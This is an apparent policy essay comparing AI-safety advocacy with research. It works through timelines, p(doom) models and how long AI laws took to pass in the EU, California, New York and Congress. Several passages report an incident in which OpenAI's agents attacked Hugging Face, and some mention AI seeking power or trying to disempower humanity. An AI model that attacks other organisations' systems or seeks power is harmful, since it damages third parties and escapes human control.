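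His most interesting argument is that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at longer timelines seems to keep less of its value if AI arrives early. Suppose early and late AI are equally likely. An urgent project would do 10 units of good if AI arrives early, and a slow one would do 14 units if it arrives late and none if it arrives early. If the urgent project is useless later, its expected value is 5 units and the slow project's is 7. If it keeps half its value, its expected value is 7.5 units, slightly more than the slow project's. But if the slow project would do 100 units of good when AI arrives late, as Ord hopes some projects would, its expected value is 50 units, far more than the urgent project's in either case.

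Some results of urgent work are more likely than others to stay useful if AI takes longer. Taylor and MacAskill note that urgent work builds a research community, which could turn to other problems. Officials who learned about AI from a lobbyist may or may not still be in government years later. Techniques seem more likely to become obsolete. Ord notes that the technology behind today's language models didn't exist nine years ago, so a method for monitoring current systems may not suit those companies build in 2035.

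Some slow work also has to start early. A group that needs ten years to train senior researchers can't train them in one year by spending ten times as much. Greenblatt has said that people do too little to build a community around the long-term future, as distinct from one around AI safety, so even he doesn't think people should drop all slow work.

### What this changes for advocacy and research

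Longer timelines make slow work more valuable relative to fast work. Because advocacy and research each include some of both, longer timelines don't favour either one as a whole.

| | More valuable if AI arrives later | Less valuable if AI arrives later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy advocacy | Movement building, support for junior political candidates, international treaties | Urgent lobbying of today's officials |
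| Research | Foundational research, new research fields | Techniques ready for companies to use now |

The value of supporting junior candidates depends heavily on when AI arrives. Taylor and MacAskill point out that state or minor national offices can lead to more powerful ones. Someone elected to a state legislature in 2028 might enter Congress in 2032 and have real influence over AI policy a few years after that. Supporting such candidates does little good if AI arrives in 2027, but could do a great deal if it arrives in 2037. Outreach to high school and university students similarly takes years to have an effect, as does helping an AI safety community grow in China, which is also more likely to be leading AI development by then.

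Longer timelines make foundational research more valuable because researchers have more time to produce something usable, and because better theories may still apply after companies change how they build AI. Ready-made safeguards lose some of their advantage over this research, although companies would still need them if AI came early.

It is less clear how much longer timelines weaken the case for urgent lobbying. Delaney thinks work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, and a law passed next year could still be in force in 2035. Lobbying loses the most value when it depends on a particular official or a passing political opportunity. Ord would also put less effort into appealing to whoever currently runs governments and AI companies, since other people may be in charge when AI arrives.

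A treaty may need years of negotiation, and Ord expects the politics to improve if AI progress is gradual. Leaders could look at dangerous AI systems that already exist instead of having to imagine them, and mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. Negotiators would also have longer to find ways of checking compliance. During the Cold War, someone worked out that the United States and the Soviet Union could saw their bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord suggests that countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

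Scher and colleagues would object that checking compliance becomes harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. They and Ord could both be right, in which case governments will become more willing to sign a treaty as it becomes harder to enforce. People who expect longer timelines therefore have a reason to start work on verification now, while most chips are still fairly easy to find.

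## The case for giving the estimates less weight

Some people think timelines and p(doom) should matter little in choosing between advocacy and research. One group argues that most useful work is worth doing no matter when AI arrives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable. Alex Bates thinks a single p(doom) obscures what matters most about the risk.

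### Decisions that don't depend on the date

Miles Brundage was working on policy at OpenAI when he wrote *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He accepted that we should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same within a more reasonable range. His list of these actions, which contains both advocacy and research, included better risk assessment, coordination between AI developers, getting competent people into companies and governments, starting serious regulation, and basic safety and policy research.

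He also doubted that better forecasts would help people prepare. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but this didn't help them much. Somebody still had to study each new system's risks, some of which he thought nobody could have predicted, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts.

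Several commenters replied with decisions that depend on timelines. One, a technical researcher, said he would scale up today's most promising methods if AGI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were ten years away, and spend more time mentoring and building the field if it were twenty. He guessed that 25–50% of AI safety researchers would also find better timeline estimates useful for choosing problems. Another commenter said that policy careers tend to pay off later than technical ones, so short timelines make them less attractive. A third pointed out that if the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, a donor can justify spending twice as much on a project that only matters in that case.

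These replies are compatible with much of what Brundage wrote. The movement may need both regulation and safety research on any plausible schedule, while timelines still affect which research to do and who should do it. The size of the change also matters. The technical researcher thought the difference between five and ten years was very important, but the difference between 20 and 25 much less so. By that standard, Lifland's move from about 2030 to 2027 is big because it removes well over half the remaining time.

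Work whose value doesn't depend on timelines can also be useless. One commenter agreed that timeline research was overrated but rejected much of Brundage's list, saying that AI regulation was plausibly a bad idea and that placing well-intentioned people at AI companies had mostly done more harm than good.

### Whether timelines help public advocacy

*Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) made a similar argument from the advocates' side. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development. She thinks people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

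She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They had forgotten that a project can do some good before it peaks, and that AI may arrive later than the median date. This is a good criticism of planning around one date, but someone who planned around the whole distribution of possible dates wouldn't make this mistake.

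The commenter tlevin replied that advocates need to know when people will make the most important decisions about AI. If the current US administration will make them, advocates need a different political strategy than if its successor will. If the decision-makers will have forgotten what people said in 2025, public communication that year was worth less compared with research. Timelines also affect how useful research on today's models will be.

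They also disagreed about whether to tell the public that AI is coming soon. Elmore thought that talking about timelines causes panic and leads people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the danger. She would rather explain why AI is dangerous and what people can do about it. tlevin answered that forecasts had drawn the attention of governments and others who were busy with many other problems, and that specific dates might help people stop treating disaster as vaguely inevitable.

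Another commenter, titotal, worried that investors who believed in short timelines but not in the danger would invest heavily in the race, and that forecasters who turned out to be wrong might lose credibility. Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper that he suspected Elmore had in mind, had also worried about investors before publication, but afterwards he found that people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to care about the risk. The venture capitalists he met mostly wanted to back startups that build on existing models, since their funds were too small to invest in the big AI companies. West admitted that the people who contacted him weren't a random sample, so this is only weak evidence that publicity is harmless.

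Even a campaign for a pause may depend on timing. One participant cited Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that campaigning doesn't use up advocates' political influence, and that people are more likely to demand a pause after an accident if they have already heard that a pause could prevent that kind of accident. If she is right, campaigners should start now whatever their timelines, but they need to know roughly how much time is left if Shulman is right.

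### Why higher risk may not make reducing it more valuable

A high p(doom) seems to make work on AI risk more important. Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

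Suppose some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The value of the work is therefore:

f × r × v/r = fv

The risk r has cancelled out. If we halve this century's risk, the gain is the same at every starting level:

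| Risk per century | Reduction from halving it | Value of surviving this century | Value of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10 points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1 point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500v | 0.5v |

When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably go extinct soon anyway, so there is less future to save. If the work removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, pessimists should value it less than optimists. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

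The same is true of a fixed shift in log-odds. A small shift d lowers the risk by r × (1 − r) × d, and multiplying this by v/r gives the shift's value, (1 − r) × d × v. A given shift removes the most risk for someone at 50%, but in Thorstad's model it is worth more to someone at 20% (0.8dv) than to someone at 50% (0.5dv). It is worth only 0.01dv to someone at 99%.

Reducing existential risk can still be valuable on this argument, since v is the value of a whole century of human life. Thorstad disputes the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), he says we can't entirely dismiss the importance of taking existential threats seriously.

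As in the earlier comparison of small shifts in log-odds, a donor could use the model to decide how much to spend on AI risk, but not how to divide the money between advocacy and research, because both aim to save the same future.

That changes if one of them lowers the risk for longer. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for a cut that lasts only this century. At a 2% risk, the permanent cut is worth 5.6v, so optimists have more reason to care whether a reduction lasts. Either policy or research might produce the more lasting reduction, since a treaty or a theory of alignment might last, while a law might be repealed by the next government and a safety technique might soon become obsolete. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today will still be reducing risk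 millions of years from now.

### The time of perils

Pessimists can escape Thorstad's conclusion if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces a high risk for a limited period, and if it survives, the risk falls to a very low level. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

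fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is never more than fv. The second is the value of making it more likely that humanity reaches the safe period, and it can be enormous. With a 20% risk per century during the perils, a 10% cut this century is worth:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
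| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The work has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so this century's work is worth little more than it is in the simple model.

People who fear AI often think the dangerous period will end within this century. If so, N is 1 and the formula simplifies to f × r × v/s, so cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth ten times as much at a 20% risk as at a 2% risk. In that case, greater danger does make the work more important, as intuition suggests.

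Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a safe period and finds all of them weak. One is that humanity will become wiser. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so even uniting all countries would make reducing the risk at most about twenty times as important to whoever was in charge, which is far less than the pessimist needs.

Another reason to expect the risk to fall comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas pessimists think they spend far too little. The third reason is that humanity will settle other planets,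 which would protect us from asteroids but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad leaves out the reason that matters most here: AI itself might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the question would take too long to address. In the abstract of an earlier version, Thorstad (2022), he limits his doubts to arguments "which do not appeal to AI".

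A commenter under Harris's summary of the paper objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, and that a critique that leaves it out attacks a straw man. Another commenter thought no one had proven that a godlike, aligned AI would fix everything, but conceded that the idea deserved more than a footnote.

The time of perils can dominate a pessimist's calculation even if she thinks it is unlikely. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the two-century version with a later risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance to the simple model. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16v on average, almost all of it from the two-century version. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader critique of Thorstad, complained that academic critics of longtermism give too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right.

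### Averaging over low and high risks

The same kind of uncertainty applies to p(doom). For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people how likely each of six steps was on the way from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system. The steps included alignment being hard and a misaligned AI being able to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the simulated risks were below 3%.

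This happens because a low probability at one step pulls down the product, and a high one elsewhere can't fully make up for it. For example, two steps of 50% multiply to 25%, but steps of 10% and 90% multiply to only 9%, although both pairs average 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

To get the 1.6%, he took the geometric mean of the simulated odds. This means multiplying the odds together and taking the 5,000th root, which gives very low risks a lot of influence. Critics objected that a person's overall probability should be the arithmetic mean, which is close to 10% in his simulations. His results support the objection, because about 5% of the simulations had a risk of at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the expected risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

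Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between an urn with 1 black ball in 100 and an urn with 50 in 100, then draw a ball. It will be black 25.5% of the time. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, and anyone who bet using that probability would lose money.

The geometric mean has better support for combining several forecasters' estimates of the same event, and Bates's data did come from a survey. But he presents his simulations as different worlds we might live in, and the arithmetic mean is the right one under that interpretation. His method also assumes that the six answers are independent, which he admits is a serious weakness.

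Bates cares more about the spread than about the 1.6%, and the criticism of his average doesn't affect that argument. He thinks funders should prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds, and spend more on finding out which we are in. In a high-risk world, we might give up much of AI's economic benefit to stay safe, whereas in a low-risk one we might mostly trust countries not to take stupid risks and respond forcefully if something went wrong. He thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that tried to disempower them.

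A wide spread, like a high p(doom), can favour either advocacy or research, depending on its cause. No law can change how hard alignment is, but if the risk depends on whether careless developers can afford to build AGI, a licensing rule could turn a high-risk world into a low-risk one.

### Choosing what works across many estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should ignore p(doom). There are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from, so each number is a guess. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

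A good track record gives us little reason to trust a forecaster about rare events. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart with a common scoring rule.

The essay recommends policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. It rejects restrictions on AI development. Elmore also recommends robust plans, but her example is a pause. They disagree because they have different standards for robustness. Elmore wants a plan that works on any timeline, and thinks the exact level of risk hardly matters above about 5%. The essay's standard is that a policy should help even if the risk is close to zero, which a pause with large downsides would not do.

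A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways, so policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Even a policy that passes both tests may be a poor choice. Suppose a donor can back either an audit law or a pause, with these illustrative benefits:

| | If the risk is low | If the risk is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit law | 1 | 3 |
| Pause | −5 | 40 |

The audit law helps in both cases, so a donor looking for robustness would choose it. But the pause does more good on average if the chance of a high-risk world is above about 14%. She therefore still has to estimate the risk, but only well enough to tell whether it is above that threshold.

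She might prefer to wait for better evidence, but that evidence may not settle much. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that worried and sceptical forecasters cared about different questions. The worried group's questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often not persuade the other group.

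Waiting also has a downside, which depends on her timelines. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to the high-risk world, so that backing the pause now is worth 4 on average. A year of study would give her a one-in-four chance of learning which world she is in, and if she doesn't find out, she will back the pause anyway. Assume the pause would start at once, but would be useless in the high-risk world if AI arrived first. On the original timelines of the donor in the earlier example, AI has a 12.5% chance of arriving within the year, and waiting is worth 4.2, slightly more than acting now. On the shorter timelines, the chance is 25% and waiting is worth only 3.2, so she should back the pause now.

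## How long advocacy takes to produce binding rules

The earlier examples assumed that a law takes three years. The laws on advanced AI that Europe and several American states have adopted since 2024 took from one year to more than four.

### From proposal to first duties

The EU's AI Act took longest. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the Council approved the final text on 21 May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the start of duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to 2 August 2025 and the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes.

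| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First safety duties | Proposal to first duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
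| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | At most 3 years, for the audits |

The EU's 51 months overstate how long the rules on general-purpose models took. Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) point out in *AI Act implementation timeline* that the 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and that the Council and Parliament added it later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) dates Parliament's negotiating position, which included such duties, to 14 June 2023. The wait from that date was about 26 months.

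The 12-month figure for California understates the time required, because SB 53 was a second attempt. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, 23 months before SB 53's duties began. With this adjustment, the EU, California and New York each took about two years. On the shorter timelines of the donor in the earlier examples, a law that takes two years has a 50% chance of taking effect before AI arrives, while one that takes 51 months has a 31% chance.

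Part of the wait comes after the vote, because legislators give companies time to prepare. This period was three months in California, about a year in New York and 14 months in the EU. Illinois has allowed at least 17 months before audits begin.

### What the rules require

Most of the provisions on catastrophic risk require companies to assess and report dangers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can also order a company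 to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, although this wouldn't stop the company from training it or using it internally.

SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and required outside audits from 2026. After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, which mainly required transparency. Dickens wrote in 2025 that SB 53's rules wouldn't fully take effect until 2030, which matched a draft that would have started audits that year. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, so the law took full effect sooner but required less of developers.

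None of these laws comes close to the halt MIRI wants, so two years is a fair estimate for a transparency campaign but probably too optimistic for a campaign to stop the largest training runs.

### Bills that fail and rules that slip

Laws that passed are also a biased sample. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of these bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and many had no organised campaign behind them, so a well-funded safety bill may have better odds.

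In February 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was promoting a modest bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. If it passes then, it will have been delayed by about a year.

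Rules can also be weakened or delayed after adoption. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mostly about discrimination. Before it took effect, xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, which brings their total wait to six years and seven months. The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

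Dickens thinks weak first laws are still worth having. In a brief review of historical examples, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not. Illinois fits this pattern, since its audit requirement followed California's transparency law, but Colorado does not.

### What advocates contributed

Advocates were directly involved in the American laws. California allows outside groups to co-sponsor a bill, which in practice means helping to write it and lobbying for it. Encode, an advocacy group founded by young activists, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation, co-sponsored SB 53 and worked closely with Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the RAISE Act.

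It is harder to say what would have happened without these groups, because Wiener and Bores had their own interest in the subject and companies had already written the safety frameworks that the laws made compulsory. Policy research also contributed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. Advocates had a bill and a willing author, but the report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53.

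Advocates have achieved much less in Congress. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Green-Lowe's group, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also organised eight briefings for over 150 staffers, and a day for safety researchers to demonstrate dangerous AI behaviour to officials. CAIP wrote a model bill for a licensing system with independent audits and emergency powers, but Congress never passed anything like it.

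CAIP's clearest results were small. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, in one case expanding the powers of a safety office. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. After CAIP endorsed one congressman, he sent AI companies a letter with phrasing similar to its candidate survey. A former employee concluded that the staff didn't really know how much difference the group had made.

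CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The same former employee gave three possible reasons, in some combination: the group wasn't very effective, funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and the funding system favoured research. People familiar with the funders said the main problem was CAIP itself, and this persuaded the employee to give more weight to the group's mistakes. It had hired too quickly, some staff were poorly suited to their jobs, it lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left after disagreements about direction. So its closure is evidence about one young organisation, and much weaker evidence that lobbying Congress doesn't work.

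CAIP's record isn't enough to determine whether it was worth funding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose its ten staff cost $4 million over two years, or about $10,000 per meeting, and that a federal safety law would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points.

| How much CAIP raised the chance of the law | Reduction in risk | Cost per percentage point of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
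| 0.1 points | 0.002 points | $2 billion |
| 0.25 points | 0.005 points | $800 million |
| 1 point | 0.02 points | $200 million |

The former employee's best guess is that the AI safety field spends about $800 million a year. If that spending lowers the risk by one percentage point, CAIP needed to raise the chance of a law by more than a quarter of a percentage point to beat the average. Any row of the table could be true given the four hundred meetings and three edits.

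ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, has more visible results in Britain. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one of its staff briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Public support is better evidence of persuasion than a count of meetings, though backbenchers risk little by giving it. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models, and Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence is unlikely to pass without the government's support. ControlAI's briefings have changed what many British politicians say in public, but after nearly two years they have not led to binding rules.

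### Voters and campaign money in 2026

American politics became much more favourable to AI regulation in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

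That question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and local disruption. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centres as a force in key races, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. Some winners also talked about larger dangers. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, and William Lawrence of Michigan, who built his campaign on opposing local data centres, called for a pause on AI development. But a voter who wants cheaper electricity may be satisfied with a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

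Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million promoting light federal regulation.

CAIP's former employee had guessed that the whole field spent $20 million a year on direct advocacy in 2025. Public First alone spent about three times that. The guess was very uncertain, and election money may disappear until the next campaign. Still, a donor who relies on the old figures will overestimate how neglected advocacy is. Public First's aims also differ from MIRI's, because Public First's funders want stricter rules but are building advanced AI themselves.

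| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

The success rates don't show which group was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Competitive races are a better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve that had been decided by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI political groups backed the losing side in nine of them, and spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

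Even those losses are weak evidence of Public First's influence. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both AI groups mostly stayed out of general elections after fighting over several primaries. Neither group, therefore, contributed much to the national swing to the Democrats.

The safety side lost the most famous primary despite spending more. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, the co-author of New York's law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future then lost support over the result. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats'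 commission on AI, and she narrowly won her primary.

Campaign spending also did not always win donors a politician's support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

### What the election changed in Congress

The Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new House will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law.

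Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted. His administration opposed even Fiefia's transparency bill, so a veto of stricter rules is quite likely.

The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's proposed ceiling. They would have to assess safety, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power is the closest any bipartisan proposal comes to what advocates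 of a halt want, although it would apply to particular companies rather than the whole industry.

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The election is the most obvious reason for the changes, since her party will control the House from January. But the changes may also lose the bill Republican votes that it needs in the Senate.

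Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents.

Voluntary rules arrived sooner. On 12 September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord came about eleven weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, much faster than any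 law in the table. But it has no legal force, so a company under pressure from a rival could abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge.

### Whether a crisis shortens the wait

Despite these delays, governments can change course quickly, and Akash gives the Patriot Act as an example. President Bush signed it 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and some of its surveillance powers came from proposals that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. Years of AI policy advocacy without a law may likewise prepare for the few weeks when one can pass.

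Advocates and sympathetic legislators got the state laws in the table through in fairly ordinary times, not in response to the summer's AI incidents. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature normally finishes its main session in May, so the bill had probably passed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In Congress, the effects are harder to separate. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but they had released a draft on 4 June, more than five weeks before the attack, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The incidents didn't start the bill, though they may have sped it up or strengthened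 it.

The AI-enabled hacks more plausibly prompted the bills that followed. Legislators have since proposed making the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, setting security standards for agents, and requiring companies to be able to switch their systems off. Public concern also grew during the year amid the hacks, but the fight over data centres was growing at the same time. We can't tell from the exit polls how many voters the hacks persuaded.

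More than four months after the Hugging Face attack became public, none of this had produced a federal statute. That will disappoint anyone who expected a serious incident to be enough, but the attack caused no deaths, and Congress spent much of the period campaigning. A worse incident might have led Congress to pass a law sooner, or to pass a badly written one.

Chip exports are a better example of groundwork succeeding. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a measure that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

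Five weeks after the report, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip-export bills into the annual defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills had been in preparation for months and changed very little. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

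One result of the scandal could be useful for AI safety, although the scandal had nothing to do with it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the measures included tags to show which country an exported chip is in, and Scher and colleagues want governments to track chips to enforce a halt. Still, the bills had advantages that most safety bills lack. They had support in both parties on national security grounds and were part of a defence package that Congress was almost certain to pass.

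When EU legislators revised the AI Act this year, they agreed on 7 May to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December, seven months after the agreement. Legislators could add it to an existing law, so they didn't need to negotiate a new act.

How much this favours groundwork depends on what happens after a crisis. On the donor's shorter timelines, a campaign with a one-in-nine chance of passing a law that takes 22 months has about a 6% chance of producing the law before AI arrives. Suppose a group instead prepares a bill for a crisis that has a 40% chance of happening a year from now, and that the bill could take effect six months after the crisis. There is a 62.5% chance that AI will not have arrived by then. The prepared bill matches the ordinary campaign if it has about a one-in-four chance of passing after the crisis.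 The same bill can be used in both approaches, which is a reason to draft it early even when it is unlikely to pass soon.

Opponents can prepare for a crisis too. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, so a hurried Congress could have used it to remove protections. Advocates who want legislators to use their text also need people in Washington when a crisis comes. CAIP had a licensing bill and contacts from hundreds of meetings on Capitol Hill, but it closed the year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

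## Whether research can produce results in time

Some people who expect AI soon think that slow research is no longer worth starting. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even the time needed to write a paper deters safety researchers whose timelines are shrinking. The earlier lag calculation seems to support them. On the donor's shorter timelines, a five-year alignment project has a 25% chance of being ready before AI arrives, and the calculation gives it no value if it is late. But AI systems might be able to finish an incomplete project.

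### Handing over unfinished research

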